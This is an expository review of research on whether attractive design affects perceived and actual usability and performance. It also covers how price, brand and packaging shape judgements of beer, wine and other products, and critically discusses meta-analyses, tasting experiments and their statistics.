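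A stereotype depends on what people have learned to associate with a good product, so it should differ between groups. In the can opener experiments, students rated the expensive ergonomic models highest for both looks and ease, while the older visitors rated the cheapest model highest for both. Monk and Lelos suggest that the older people preferred the model they knew from home and were sceptical about learning an unfamiliar one. Monk and Lelos also interpret the close match between ratings of looks and ease as a sign that people judge a product as a whole.

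The best evidence for mood as an explanation comes from the online shop study, but there mood worked in the opposite direction from the one Tractinsky's team had in mind. A hard-to-use shop put people in a bad mood, which lowered their opinion of its looks. In the coffee machine study, the harder machine was also rated less attractive, but its users did not report significantly more distress, so irritation may not have been the reason.

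Hassenzahl and Monk offer a different account, in which people infer usability from a general sense that the product is good. *User-Experience from an Inference Perspective* (van Schaik, Hassenzahl and Ling, 2012) explains it with a webcam in a shop. The customer can see the webcam through its transparent box but cannot try it, and so has to guess how reliable and easy to use it is. Its looks contribute to an overall impression, and the customer assumes that the qualities they cannot see match that impression. On this view, people believe that a good product is probably good in most respects, not that beauty itself makes things easy to use.

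The supporting evidence comes from an analysis of 430 ratings of 21 interactive products, in which beauty and rated usability had a correlation of 0.53. When the researchers added a rating of overall goodness to the model, the direct link from beauty to usability fell almost to zero (−0.07). Hassenzahl and Monk found the same pattern in four sets of data, whether they averaged over people or over products, and concluded that researchers had overstated the relationship between beauty and usability. van Schaik and colleagues report that the model also held in three further studies of websites, including after people had used them.

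However, the analysis cannot show which judgement came first. van Schaik and colleagues raise this objection to other people's models. They imagine people who like a product because it is innovative, know nothing about its usability, and give it a high usability score because they like it. An analyst who assumes that people base their overall opinion on usability would wrongly conclude that usability made them like the product. The same caution applies to their own model, because a rating of goodness may only reflect what all the ratings have in common. The model also fits the online shop results poorly. People should rely on looks most when they have nothing else to go on, yet those who had seen only a screenshot did not rate the prettier shop more usable.

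The habits of the people answering are another thing that ratings have in common. Some give high scores to everything. Suppose each person's rating of ease and rating of beauty both contain the same personal generosity *g*, plus a part specific to that question, and the specific parts are unrelated. If *g* makes up a share *h* of the variation in both ratings, then

correlation(ease, beauty) = *h*.

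With *h* = 0.4 the two ratings correlate at 0.4, even though nobody's opinion of beauty has influenced their opinion of ease.

Grishin and Gillan think something like this happened in their study. Within each of the four versions of the portal, first-day usability scores correlated with scores on one beauty questionnaire (at 0.26, 0.37, 0.45 and 0.55), but changing the portal's looks did not change the usability scores. Sauer and Sonderegger also found consistently high correlations between rated attractiveness and rated usability, but no effect of looks on usability. A correlation between the two ratings is therefore poor evidence that one causes the other.

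The correlations also depend heavily on how researchers ask about beauty. For ratings of creativity and originality, rather than neatness and professional design, the portal's four correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.29. Each group had only 26 to 33 people, so chance explains some of the spread. Still, the same set of tasks on one website produced correlations from −0.25 to 0.55, which makes the wide variation among the 25 correlations in Hassenzahl and Monk's review less surprising. They noted that researchers rarely tested whether a correlation would hold for other products.

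### What could reconcile the results

One difference between the experiments is how far apart the attractive and ugly versions really were. The published F statistics allow a rough comparison. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the gap between their average ratings, in standard deviations, is about

√(F × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

| Experiment | Gap in rated attractiveness | Gap in rated ease of use |
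|---|---|---|
| Can openers, students (Monk and Lelos) | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Phones, pupils (Sonderegger and Sauer) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Can openers, over-60s rating looks and ease | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Can openers, over-60s rating ease only | not measured | 0.9 |
| Patient portal (Grishin and Gillan) | 0.7 | less than 0.2 |
| Coffee machine (Sauer and Sonderegger) | 0.6 | less than 0.2 |

Among the studies that report differences in both looks and ease, the two with the largest differences in looks found the two clear effects on ease. Each effect was about half the size of the difference in looks, or slightly less. If the same proportion held for the portal and the coffee machine, the expected effect on ease would be around 0.3 standard deviations, which studies of 110 to 117 people would miss more often than not. Grishin and Gillan raise this possibility themselves. Their better-looking portal scored only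 5.26 out of 10 for attractiveness, so they were comparing a mediocre design with an ugly one.

Two results don't fit this explanation. The over-60s who rated only ease showed a large gap, even though the colours had made little impression on the earlier group. The online shop, where the study found no effect, is harder to explain because its two designs differed by 2.1 points in the pilot ratings, almost exactly as much as the phones did. People in that pilot saw both designs, which may have exaggerated the difference, but the shop still looks like a fair test.

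The severity of the fault could also matter. People who cannot find the product in a shop have something definite to judge and less need to rely on the shop's looks. The can openers and phones had no deliberate faults, and the cash machine in Tractinsky's experiment had only mild ones. But severity cannot be the whole explanation, because half the people in each four-version experiment used a version without the added faults. If looks counted whenever nothing went wrong, those people should have rated the attractive version easier, and the effect of looks would have depended on usability. Grishin and Gillan tested for this in their usability ratings, as did Sauer and Sonderegger, and neither pair found it.

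The effect of looks weakened with use in some of the earlier studies that Sauer and Sonderegger review. One study found an effect only before people had used the product, and another found that the effect faded over two weeks with a phone. In a third, the penalty for an ugly design shrank with repeated use within a single session. This would make sense if people rely on looks until they have experience with the product. *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* also reports that ratings of a website based on its appearance are a poor guide to ratings after use.

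But the pupils' ratings of their phones hardly changed during a session of about 20 minutes, and the portal showed no effect of looks that could have faded after the first day. Grishin and Gillan did not ask people to rate the portal before they used it, so they could have missed an effect that disappeared within the first few minutes. The kind of product may also make a difference. Sauer and Sonderegger suggest that looks matter more when people identify with a product, which is more likely with a teenager's phone than with a coffee machine in a psychology department.

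It also matters whether people can tell that they have failed. The shop's users knew whether the right item was in the cart, but the portal's users often did not know whether they had found the right page, because the software moved on to the next task whether they pressed "Task Complete" or "Abandon Task". It did not correct anyone who had read the wrong number off the screen. On the hard versions, people correctly completed an average of fewer than 0.4 of their three tasks each day, compared with about 1.3 on the easy versions.

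Usability ratings rose over the four days, but the number of tasks completed correctly did not. People gave up less often but finished more tasks incorrectly. Grishin and Gillan conclude that the ratings reflected whether people believed they had succeeded. People also got faster, which may have raised ratings, although speed explained only about 2% of the variation in them. The portal's looks had nothing to do with people mistakenly believing they had succeeded. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a fact they don't know is in a similar position, since a wrong answer completes the task as smoothly as a right one.

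### Do good looks hide problems in usability tests?

Usability practitioners often warn that people forgive the faults of a good-looking design, so a company testing one will not hear about them. Sauer and Sonderegger say that such concerns drove much of the research. The warning covers two risks. Good looks might make people less likely to notice a fault or less bothered by it, which is masking in the strict sense. Or people might notice the fault and mark the design down for it, but also give it extra points for its looks, so the total score still seems fine.

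To test for masking, researchers have to compare what the fault costs in each design:

masking = (drop in rating caused by the fault in the ugly design) − (drop caused by the same fault in the attractive design).

If the attractive design hides the fault, the result is above zero. In the patient portal study, the difference was not statistically significant (F = 2.04, p = 0.16), and Sauer and Sonderegger found no such difference for the coffee machine either. Tractinsky's team found only a slight tendency in this direction, which could have been due to chance.

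Testing whether good looks hide usability faults takes many more people than testing the effect of looks alone, because it means comparing how much the faults lower ratings of an attractive version and an unattractive one. On average, the portal's faults lowered usability ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations. An experiment with 117 people would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting the effect if good looks had hidden the faults completely, but only about a 20% chance if they had hidden half the damage. The evidence therefore counts against complete masking but not against partial masking.

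The evidence that looks can inflate a total score is stronger. Ratings of two phones that worked identically differed by 0.8 of a point out of seven because of their casing. A company that compared designs by questionnaire alone could therefore have chosen a prettier phone with a modest fault over a plainer one without it, even if users noticed the fault. Asking separately about looks and ease of use would only partly solve this, since the pupils were asked specifically about usability and still rated the attractive phone higher.

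Watching what people do protects a tester better. On the hard version of the portal, people completed 0.36 of their three tasks correctly each day with the attractive design and 0.37 with the ugly one, so counting correct answers would have revealed the problem whichever design was used.

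## Do people perform better with attractive interfaces?

On average, people perform slightly better with attractive interfaces, but the size of the gain varies a lot between experiments. *Visual Aesthetics and Performance* (Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues, 2019) pooled 25 studies that measured performance and found a small average gain with more attractive designs. A larger analysis from 2026 found a bigger gain. This is the strongest evidence that good presentation can help people as well as impress them.

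### Why looks might affect performance

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, claimed in 2002 that "attractive things work better". He argued that an attractive design puts people in a good mood, which helps them think, particularly when a task calls for creativity or problem-solving. He also expected people who feel good about a product to overlook its flaws. This can do harm when the flaw is a wrong figure on the screen rather than an awkward button they can work around.

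Thielsch and colleagues described two other explanations for better performance. Szabo and Kanuka argued that a good design takes less mental effort, because people find things sooner on a simple, coherent screen, without searching deliberately. Sonderegger and Sauer, who ran the phone experiment with Swiss pupils, suggested that an attractive device puts people at ease or absorbs them in the task, so they try harder. They also described an opposite effect, which they called "prolongation of joyful experience", in which people who enjoy looking at a product may concentrate less on the task and take longer over it.

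These explanations predict different results. If Norman is right, attractive designs should help most with creative work. If the gain comes from easier processing, it should appear when people search a screen, and be larger when the screen is hard to take in. If people linger on attractive designs, they should be slower but no less accurate. The idea that attractive designs motivate people is harder to test, because a motivated person might work faster or take more care. Thielsch and colleagues knew of no experiment on interfaces that had tested it directly.

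### The 2019 meta-analysis

Thielsch and colleagues searched two databases and found 1,446 records published between 1990 and July 2017, of which 13 met their criteria. They added nine studies from an earlier review and three from requests for unpublished work, for a total of 101 results from 3,025 people. To qualify, a study had to measure performance objectively, have people rate the designs' appearance, and control for other differences, such as what the product could do.

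They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with the attractive version − average with the unattractive version) / SD,

where SD is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. J = 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1) is a correction for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate the gap. With 60 people it is 0.99, so it rarely matters much. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

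The average was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.21. One way to picture this is to pick one user of the attractive version and one user of the plain version at random. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the chance that the first person does better is

P = Φ(g/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For g = 0.12 the answer is 53%, compared with 50% if looks made no difference. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 51% and 56%.

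Thielsch and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.3 and 0.5, and in about 27% of settings the attractive version would make people perform worse. Thielsch and colleagues' conclusion that attractive designs do not in general harm performance is a fair reading of the average, but a company can't assume that its own redesign will be harmless.

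To try to explain the variation, they compared studies on six factors: the kind of product, the task, the users' goal, the measure of performance, the measure of looks, and the design features researchers changed. None of the differences was statistically significant. The estimates for the kind of product and the measure of performance show why the question is still open.

| Group of results | Studies | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
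|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 | 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.64 |
| Mobile devices | 6 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Websites | 15 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 22 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Time | 15 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Extra information needed | 5 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.27 |

It is unclear whether attractiveness improves performance more with software than with websites. Only the interval for software excludes zero, but that estimate depends on four studies, and the difference between software and websites has p = 0.07. The difference between accuracy and time is similarly uncertain (p = 0.08). If it is real, attractive designs make people more accurate without making them faster, which Norman's theory does not specifically predict.

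The average may be a little too high. When Thielsch and colleagues plotted the results, small studies showed large gains more often than small gains, a pattern that appears when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. But only four results caused the imbalance, and three came from a single study of web-based teaching. That study had eight participants and gains as high as 2.2 standard deviations. Another study had ten participants and gains as high as 2.0.

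The pool of studies is also incomplete. Most of the researchers who were asked for missing figures did not reply or had not kept the data properly. Thielsch and colleagues cite nine studies as finding no effect on performance, but four of these are missing from their analysis, including Tractinsky's cash-machine experiment. Some studies that found gains are missing too, so it is hard to say whether the omissions raise or lower the average.

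### The 2026 update

Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch published a second meta-analysis in 2026. According to the University of Wuppertal's announcement, *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026), they started with around 40,000 publications, selected studies with the help of AI, and kept 31 with 18,794 participants. They found a "small to medium" gain in performance, larger than the 2019 figure, but the announcement gives no effect size or confidence interval. Small to medium usually means a g between 0.2 and 0.5, so a random user of the attractive version would beat a random user of the plain one between 56% and 64% of the time.

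Unless the two analyses counted people differently, more than 80% of these participants must be new, because the first analysis had only 3,025. The average study also had about 600 participants, compared with 121 in the first analysis. Large studies are less prone to exaggerated gains than small ones, so a higher average from them deserves more weight. However, the second analysis is not an independent confirmation, because Thielsch led the first and co-wrote the second.

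Part of the increase may come from the 2026 team's decision to include only studies whose participants perceived one design as more attractive than the other. This rule is reasonable, because an experiment in which nobody notices the better design cannot show the effect of better design and would pull the average towards zero. But the result then applies only to noticeable differences in attractiveness, so a company making a subtle change, such as a slightly different shade of blue, should expect a smaller improvement.

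The rule could also inflate the average if people rated the looks after doing the tasks. In several of the experiments on usability ratings, people who had struggled with a product then found it uglier. If a new design happened to be easier to use, people would do better and also rate it more attractive, so the study would be included. An equally polished design that didn't affect performance would get ratings similar to its rival's, and that study would be excluded. Collecting ratings before use, or from a separate group of people, would avoid this problem.

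According to the announcement, the individual studies also differed clearly, so the larger pool did not remove the variation. The team has listed ten factors that might explain it, for future researchers to test.

### Difficult screens

Two experiments suggest that looks help most when the interface is hard to use. The first is by Moshagen and colleagues. Thielsch and colleagues single it out as the only study in the 2019 pool that varied looks and explicitly compared good and poor usability. The 257 volunteers searched for information on a health website, which came in four versions, attractive or unattractive and easy or hard to use. Poor usability made people slower and increased their errors. People with the attractive design finished faster than people with the unattractive one, but only on the hard-to-use site.

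This differs from masking because the people on the attractive site actually lost less time to its faults. It could still mislead the site's owner, who would see smaller delays in testing and might not fix the menus.

Moshagen and colleagues' finding may not generalise. Minge and Thüring did not find the same pattern in a 2018 experiment. An attractive design also did not help people on the hard version of the patient portal, but that study counted correct tasks, whereas Moshagen and colleagues found that people worked faster, so both results could be right.

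The second experiment used single icons instead of whole websites. In the Psychonomic Society's *When the going gets tough the beautiful get going*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky describes how Reppa and McDougall asked people to memorise an icon and then find it among nine others. People located appealing icons about a tenth of a second faster, but only when the icons were complex, abstract or unfamiliar. Reppa and McDougall varied appeal separately from complexity, so the gain did not come just from appealing icons being simpler.

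A tenth of a second is small, and would save someone who looks for an icon 500 times a day only 50 seconds. But the result helps identify the cause. The participants heard nothing about looks and had little time to think about them, and a general good mood from a pleasing set of icons would have helped with every search, whichever icon was the target. The result therefore fits easier processing better than it fits Norman's account.

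### Reading and understanding

Readers of a web page, like readers of an AI assistant's answer, mostly need to understand a text. Thielsch (2019), in *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance in different virtual tasks*, tested whether a website's attractiveness affects how well people do this. The 331 participants, aged 16 to 81, came from a German online panel, and each used one of two versions of a medical website with the same content. The attractive version had a restrained colour scheme, and the unattractive one mixed fonts and many colours.

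Participants first read a 296-word text about Broca aphasia, a speech disorder, and answered questions worth up to eight points. They then listed ways to distract a nervous hospital patient. Finally, they read about a second kind of aphasia and had to identify which kind a patient had from a speech sample.

| Task | Attractive site | Unattractive site |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the text (out of 8) | 6.20 | 5.95 |
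| Ideas listed | 4.00 | 4.44 |
| Correct diagnosis | 46% | 43% |
| Time on questions | 359 seconds | 356 seconds |
| Time on ideas | 261 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Time on diagnosis | 139 seconds | 132 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse with the attractive interface on the creative task, where Norman expected the largest benefit. The researchers also told some participants to treat the tasks as a chance to learn and others to compete for a prize, because earlier studies of learning had tended to find gains from attractive design. These instructions made no difference either.

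The experiment contradicts the meta-analyses less than it seems to. The gap on the reading questions is 0.16 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2019 average for accuracy. With 331 people, a study has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.12. It would need around 2,200 people for an 80% chance. Many of the null results in this field are therefore weak evidence against a small effect.

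The analysis may also have removed some of the effect, because it adjusted for the mood, motivation and stress that participants reported during the study. If an attractive site helps by improving mood or motivation, adjusting for them removes the part of the benefit that the theories predict. But the unadjusted averages in the table are also close together, so the adjustment is unlikely to have removed a large gain.

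The design did change people's opinion of the text. After the tasks, they rated how enjoyable, clear, informative and trustworthy the site's content was. The average was 4.76 out of seven on the attractive site and 4.10 on the unattractive one, a gap of 0.67 standard deviations. They also rated the attractive site easier to use. Design may reasonably affect how enjoyable and clear a text is, but both sites used the same words, so the information was equally good. The attractive design raised people's opinion of the content about four times as much as it raised their scores on it, and the gain in scores could have been due to chance. Anyone who had only the ratings would have greatly overestimated how much the design helped.

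A smartphone app study gave a more favourable result. In *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users’ experience and performance*, Perrig, Ueffing and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 281 people an attractive or an unattractive version of a web app, let them explore it, and then asked them questions about its content. They report that the results "point toward" more correct answers with the attractive version. In the abstract, they then conclude that an appealing app increases objective performance, which is a stronger claim than that wording supports.

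Gains are larger with teaching materials. Lecture slides by Rey, a professor at Chemnitz University of Technology, cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Wong and Adesope of "emotional design", which means adding features such as appealing colours or human-like faces to lessons. Across 28 results from 2,434 people, learners remembered more from these materials (g = 0.35), so a random learner given the emotional version would outscore a random learner given the plain one about 60% of the time. These features might help more by directing attention than by being attractive. For example, a face drawn on a blood cell in a biology lesson makes the learner look at the cell, which a pleasant background would not do. In the 2019 analysis of interfaces, the six studies with learning goals had an average effect of only 0.11, about the same as the other studies.

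### Speed and lingering

The pupils with the attractive phone showed the clearest gain in speed, apparently because they took fewer wrong turns in identical menus. To confirm that the phones were equally difficult to operate, Sonderegger and Sauer calculated the average time per click, which was 3.0 for the attractive phone and 3.1 for the ugly one. If the pupils clicked at the same pace but finished sooner, they must have used fewer clicks.

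Easier processing is a poor explanation here, because a nicer casing cannot make a menu clearer. Pupils who liked their phone may have paid more attention, as the motivation theory predicts. The result could also be due to chance, since the groups were small, or to gender, since the mix of pupils in each class meant that 19 girls used the attractive phone and only 12 used the ugly one. Sonderegger and Sauer included gender in their analysis, but that is less reliable than starting with balanced groups.

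Sonderegger and Sauer mention two earlier studies with the opposite result, one of a simulated electronic phonebook and one of their own on a mobile phone. In both, people performed worse with the more attractive version, which Sonderegger and Sauer took as cautious support for lingering. In a later website experiment by Sonderegger and others, people using the attractive site needed significantly fewer clicks but were not significantly faster. Fewer clicks in about the same time would mean longer pauses between clicks. Lingering would produce that pattern, but so would tiredness or care.

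Perrig and colleagues summarise a proposal that could reconcile these results. People may work harder with an attractive product when they have a job to do, and spend longer with it when they are using it for fun. Laboratory tasks test this poorly because they are short and give participants little reason to hurry or enjoy themselves. Thielsch notes that people could tolerate an ugly website for 10 to 20 minutes, while an office worker using one for eight hours a day might lose motivation. On this view, an ugly design can lower people's performance, but an attractive one does not raise it above normal.

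### Attractive or easier to read?

Many of the designs that researchers call attractive are also easier to read. The 2019 pool includes experiments on text contrast, fonts and line length. In each case, people rated one version as better looking, but the same change could also affect reading speed. Requiring the versions to work alike does not remove this problem, because two pages can have the same functions but differ in legibility.

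The effects of attractiveness and clarity on performance are hard to separate because people tend to find clear designs attractive. Perrig and colleagues cite research in which symmetry had the largest influence on how attractive people found a website, and in which more complex pages got lower ratings for looks. Symmetrical, uncluttered pages are probably also quicker to search. Schrepp and colleagues use visual clarity to explain why people rate beautiful screens as easier to use, and it could also explain why people perform better with them. According to one theory of processing fluency, the felt ease of taking something in, people find things beautiful partly because they are easy to process. In that case, ease of processing would improve performance, and beauty would be a by-product of it.

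The 2019 analysis gives weak support for this. Studies that changed typography or layout found average effects of 0.19 and 0.13, while those that changed texture or shape, which have less to do with reading, found 0.05 and 0.07. These differences are far from statistically significant and could easily be chance, and most of the studies changed several features at once.

Legibility alone doesn't explain the results of the icon and phone experiments. Reppa and McDougall held the icons' complexity constant and still found a gain, and the phones differed only in their shells. The unattractive medical website's clashing fonts and colours should have made it harder to read, but people scored about as well on it as on the attractive one. Legibility probably explains part of the average gain, but no one has measured how much.

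Someone who wants to reproduce the benefit elsewhere has more reason to know which quality helps than a company choosing between two designs, which only needs its users to finish sooner or make fewer mistakes. If the benefit comes from order, bold type and headings will speed up a reader only where they mark real divisions in the text. A decorative arrangement could look just as tidy without saving any time.

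## How do packaging, price and brand change what people think of a product?

Price, brand and packaging can change people's opinion of an otherwise identical product. With drinks, they also seem to change how much people enjoy the taste, and a few studies report that they change how well people solve puzzles or read words. The evidence is strongest for opinion, fairly good for taste and limited for performance.

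These experiments avoid a problem in the research on interfaces, where changing the look of a screen could also make it easier to read. An experimenter can pour the same wine from two bottles, so any difference people report cannot come from the wine.

### Cues inside and outside the product

A quality cue is any feature people use to infer quality they have not checked. The consumer researchers Jerry Olson and Jacob Jacoby divided these cues into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic cue is part of the product, so changing it changes the product. An extrinsic cue comes from the way the product is sold. For beer, *Allison and Uhl Revisited* (Uhl and Mauser, 1979) lists taste and aroma as intrinsic cues, and brand name, price and the shop's image as extrinsic ones. Packaging is also extrinsic, since a new label leaves the beer the same.

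Louis Cheskin, an American marketing consultant, argued that people transfer their feelings about a package to its contents. He was claiming more than that people use the package as a clue to quality. A shopper might infer that a heavy bottle probably holds good wine. That inference may well be sound, because more expensive products are somewhat better in most markets, and the shopper can drop it on learning that the bottle is for show. In Cheskin's account, the wine simply seems better to the drinker, without any such reasoning. This transfer of feeling could change what people experience when they drink the wine, whereas an inference might change only what they say about it.

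### Beer and wine without the label

In a classic 1964 test of beer labels, Allison and Uhl gave a few hundred volunteers five popular lagers, which experts said differed noticeably in taste. According to the magazine Money, people rated their preferred brands higher when the bottles had labels, but without labels they "showed virtually no preferences for certain beers over others". Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences people perceived came mainly from the brewers' marketing.

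Fifteen years later, Uhl returned to the question with Gary Mauser, and they criticized the original method. The volunteers had rated the beers one at a time, which is a poor test of whether someone can tell two beers apart, and the five brands covered only part of what shops sold. Uhl and Mauser had 240 students compare pairs drawn from nine beers sold in British Columbia, from light lagers to ales. Each student judged three pairs labeled with brand names and three labeled with code numbers. The students believed the coded beers were possible new products, but they were the same nine brands.

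Labels changed the students' judgements of how strong, light, full-bodied and filling the beers were, but had no significant effect on their judgements of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness. Uhl and Mauser's explanation is that a brand affects how people judge the qualities it has a reputation for. American beers had a reputation for being lighter than Canadian ones, and Olympia, an American brand, seemed heavier when its name was hidden.

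Uhl and Mauser also report that labels did not significantly change which beers people preferred, which they take as a sign that drinkers can distinguish brands by taste. This part of the study is weak. They required significance at the 1% level and say that the result for preference came quite close. Only eight students in each group compared each pair of beers. In their plot, judgements with and without labels matched closely, with preference one of two exceptions. Everyone tasted the labelled and unlabelled beers in the same order, and the paper contradicts itself about which came first.

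People's ability to tell beers apart depends on the beers. Gevirtz's Reuters article *For Euro pale lagers difference is in label, not taste* reports that Almenberg, Dreber and Goldstein found drinkers "largely unable to distinguish" three European pale lagers, Heineken, Stella Artois and Czechvar, in blind tastings. This is compatible with Uhl and Mauser's finding, because a light lager and an ale differ more than two pale lagers do. If two beers taste alike, a drinker who prefers one for its label is not overlooking a better-tasting beer.

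A label can do more harm when the products differ in quality. Rivkin, in *Name Recognition Tops Taste Perception*, describes a test in which the best of three peanut butters came in a jar with an unfamiliar label, and a worse one came in a jar from a well-known national brand. In that test, 73% of tasters chose the worse peanut butter and only 20% chose the better one. This is masking, since the brand led people to underrate a difference in quality. But the figures come from the website of a branding consultancy, which has an interest in showing that brands are powerful.

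The largest set of blind tastings concerns wine. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better*, analysed 6,175 ratings that 506 volunteers gave to 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the person pouring nor the person drinking knew anything about a wine except its colour. Each drinker called the wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. They then fitted a line relating the rating to the logarithm of the price, with separate lines for the 12% of drinkers who had some wine training and for everyone else:

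untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

For untrained drinkers, the fitted line predicts a rating of 2.23 for a $10 wine and 2.12 for a $100 wine, so they liked the expensive wine slightly less. For trained drinkers, it predicts 2.10 and 2.30, but the evidence for this increase is weak (p ≈ 0.095). Price and training together explained about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

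The study is less informative about very expensive wine than its price range suggests. When Goldstein and colleagues removed the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample, the remaining wines cost $6 to $15, so only about a tenth of the ratings were for wines above $15. Within this narrower range, untrained drinkers' dislike of the more expensive wines was somewhat stronger than in the full sample. The volunteers were also probably more educated than the general public and more likely to work in the food and wine trades.

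Other tests suggest that many drinkers can't taste the difference at all. The economist Roman Weil gave people three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and asked which was the odd one out. The two wines in each test differed about tenfold in price. In one test they came from a good and a bad vintage, and 41% of people answered correctly, when guessing alone would give 33%. If a share *d* of tasters can tell the wines apart and the rest guess, then

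share correct = *d* + (1 − *d*)/3,

so *d* is only about one in nine. Weil also found that people who picked the odd glass were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one. By the same formula, though, about 70% of their correct answers were lucky guesses, so this says little about the preferences of the few who could taste the difference.

### The same wine at two prices

In blind tastings, untrained drinkers don't enjoy expensive wine more than cheap wine. To show that knowing the price changes their opinion, an experimenter has to vary the stated price and keep the wine the same.

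In a 2008 study by Plassmann and colleagues, described in Goldstein's *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020), people lying in a brain scanner tasted one $45 wine several times, sometimes with its true price and sometimes with a false price of $5. They rated it more pleasant at the higher price, and the scans showed more activity in frontal areas of the brain associated with pleasure and reward. Goldstein concludes that people who enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive are not pretending.

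The scans make it less likely that people were pretending, but they don't show what had changed. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, a review of imaging research, reports that activity in a frontal area also tracks how much people are willing to pay for food. A high price could therefore increase frontal activity because people value the wine more, whether or not it tastes better to them.

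Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, ran a follow-up using identical wines with different prices. They report that the brain's valuation system and a region at the front of the brain played a key part in translating prices into ratings of pleasantness. Plassmann co-wrote the study, so it extends her earlier result but is not an independent check on it.

In 2004, McClure and colleagues used a brain scanner to study cola. According to Goldstein and colleagues' summary, people found that a drink tasted better with the name of their favourite brand on it than with no label. Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, objects to brand studies that compare labelled with unlabelled drinks. People who see the brands may choose the one they think the experimenter regards as right, or the one they usually buy, to be consistent, even if it doesn't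 taste best to them.

Using false prices also means deceiving people, which economists generally avoid, so Goldstein devised a test with true prices. Each taster tried two identical bottles of wine, one with its label and price tag showing and the other in a brown paper bag, and said which they liked better. Of the 35 people whose visible bottle cost $5, only 26% preferred it to the one in the bag. Of the 18 whose visible bottle cost $50, 59% preferred it, which is not significantly different from an even split.

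Goldstein suggests that a low price puts people off more than a high price attracts them, because a loss can hurt more than an equal gain pleases. There are too few data to support this. The low price moved choices 24 percentage points away from an even split and the high price moved them 9 points, but the difference between these shifts is only about as large as its standard error. In the amounts people said they would pay, the high price had the larger effect. They offered $4.78 more for the visible $50 wine than for the hidden one, and $2.19 less for the visible $5 wine, though there is less room for a large discount on a wine that its owner expects to sell for $5.

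Another weakness of the design is that tasters had to choose one wine. The glasses held the same wine, so tasters could only go by the price tag. Someone could pick the $50 bottle because of its price without enjoying it more.

Experience with wine does not necessarily protect people from being swayed by what they are told about it. In *Impact of Wine Tasters' Expectations on Wine Quality Ratings and Willingness-to-Pay*, experienced tasters expressed stronger opinions than others and changed their evaluations more after receiving misleading information about a wine. They may know more about what a price or reputation usually implies, and so adjust their evaluations more.

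### Telling people before or after they taste

A rating alone can't show whether a cue changes how a drink tastes to people or only how they judge it. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, tested this by varying when people received information about the drink.

Researchers offered pub customers two beers. One was regular Budweiser or Sam Adams, and the other, which they called "MIT brew", was the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, a second learned about it before tasting, and a third learned after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

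About 60% of the people who never learned about the vinegar preferred the beer that contained it. Far fewer of those who knew before tasting did. Among those who learned after tasting, the share was only a little lower than in the first group, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew* describes the drop as not significant. The researchers had expected the news to put people off, but not that the timing would matter so much.

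The timing is informative because news that comes after the last sip cannot change what the beer tasted like. It can still change the answer, for example if people feel foolish admitting that they like vinegar in beer. Let *r* be the effect of the news on what people say and *e* its effect on the experience of drinking. The shares of people preferring the vinegar beer are then

told afterwards = never told + *r*

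told beforehand = never told + *r* + *e*

If knowing about the vinegar had changed only what people said, the two groups told about it would have given similar answers. They did not, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the knowledge changed the taste.

The subtraction assumes that *r* is the same in both groups, but it may not be, because people may settle on a favourite as they drink. In a pilot for his own version of the experiment, Williams found that many participants blurted out a preference before he asked for it. Someone who has already decided may not reconsider, so news that comes late could have little influence on their answer even if it would have swayed them a minute earlier. Under this explanation, learning the news early changes the decision but not the taste.

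Williams also objects that calling the vinegar beer "MIT brew" might have made it sound special to people who didn't know about the vinegar, particularly beside Budweiser, which some customers said didn't deserve to be called beer. People who expected vinegar might also have swallowed quickly or tried not to notice the taste. Lee and colleagues thought that unlikely with such a simple task, but information can change how people pay attention. In Hoch and Ha's study, people who were given information about shirts before examining them spent longer looking at them than other participants did.

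People also differ in what they expect. Lee and colleagues asked a separate sample whether vinegar would make beer taste better or worse, and 80% thought plain beer would taste better. The other 20% might have been pleased to learn that their beer contained vinegar. Williams shows that if such people react differently depending on when they learn this, the overall pattern could arise even though early information had no stronger effect on anyone.

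He then ran a version with lemonade at a free stand on a cycle path in Somerville, Massachusetts. People compared regular lemonade with a slightly diluted one, and he called both "samples of lemonade" so that the names would not reveal the difference. Among the 75 people who expressed a preference, 50% of those who never learned of the difference chose the diluted lemonade, compared with 53.8% of those who learned beforehand and 60% of those who learned afterwards. None of these differences was significant.

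This is only weak evidence against the original result. Each group had about 25 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more. "Diluted" is also a milder warning than "contains vinegar", and may even appeal to someone who has stopped halfway through a run on a hot afternoon. The men's answers resembled those in the beer study, but only five men were in the group that learned afterwards. Williams treats his findings as preliminary.

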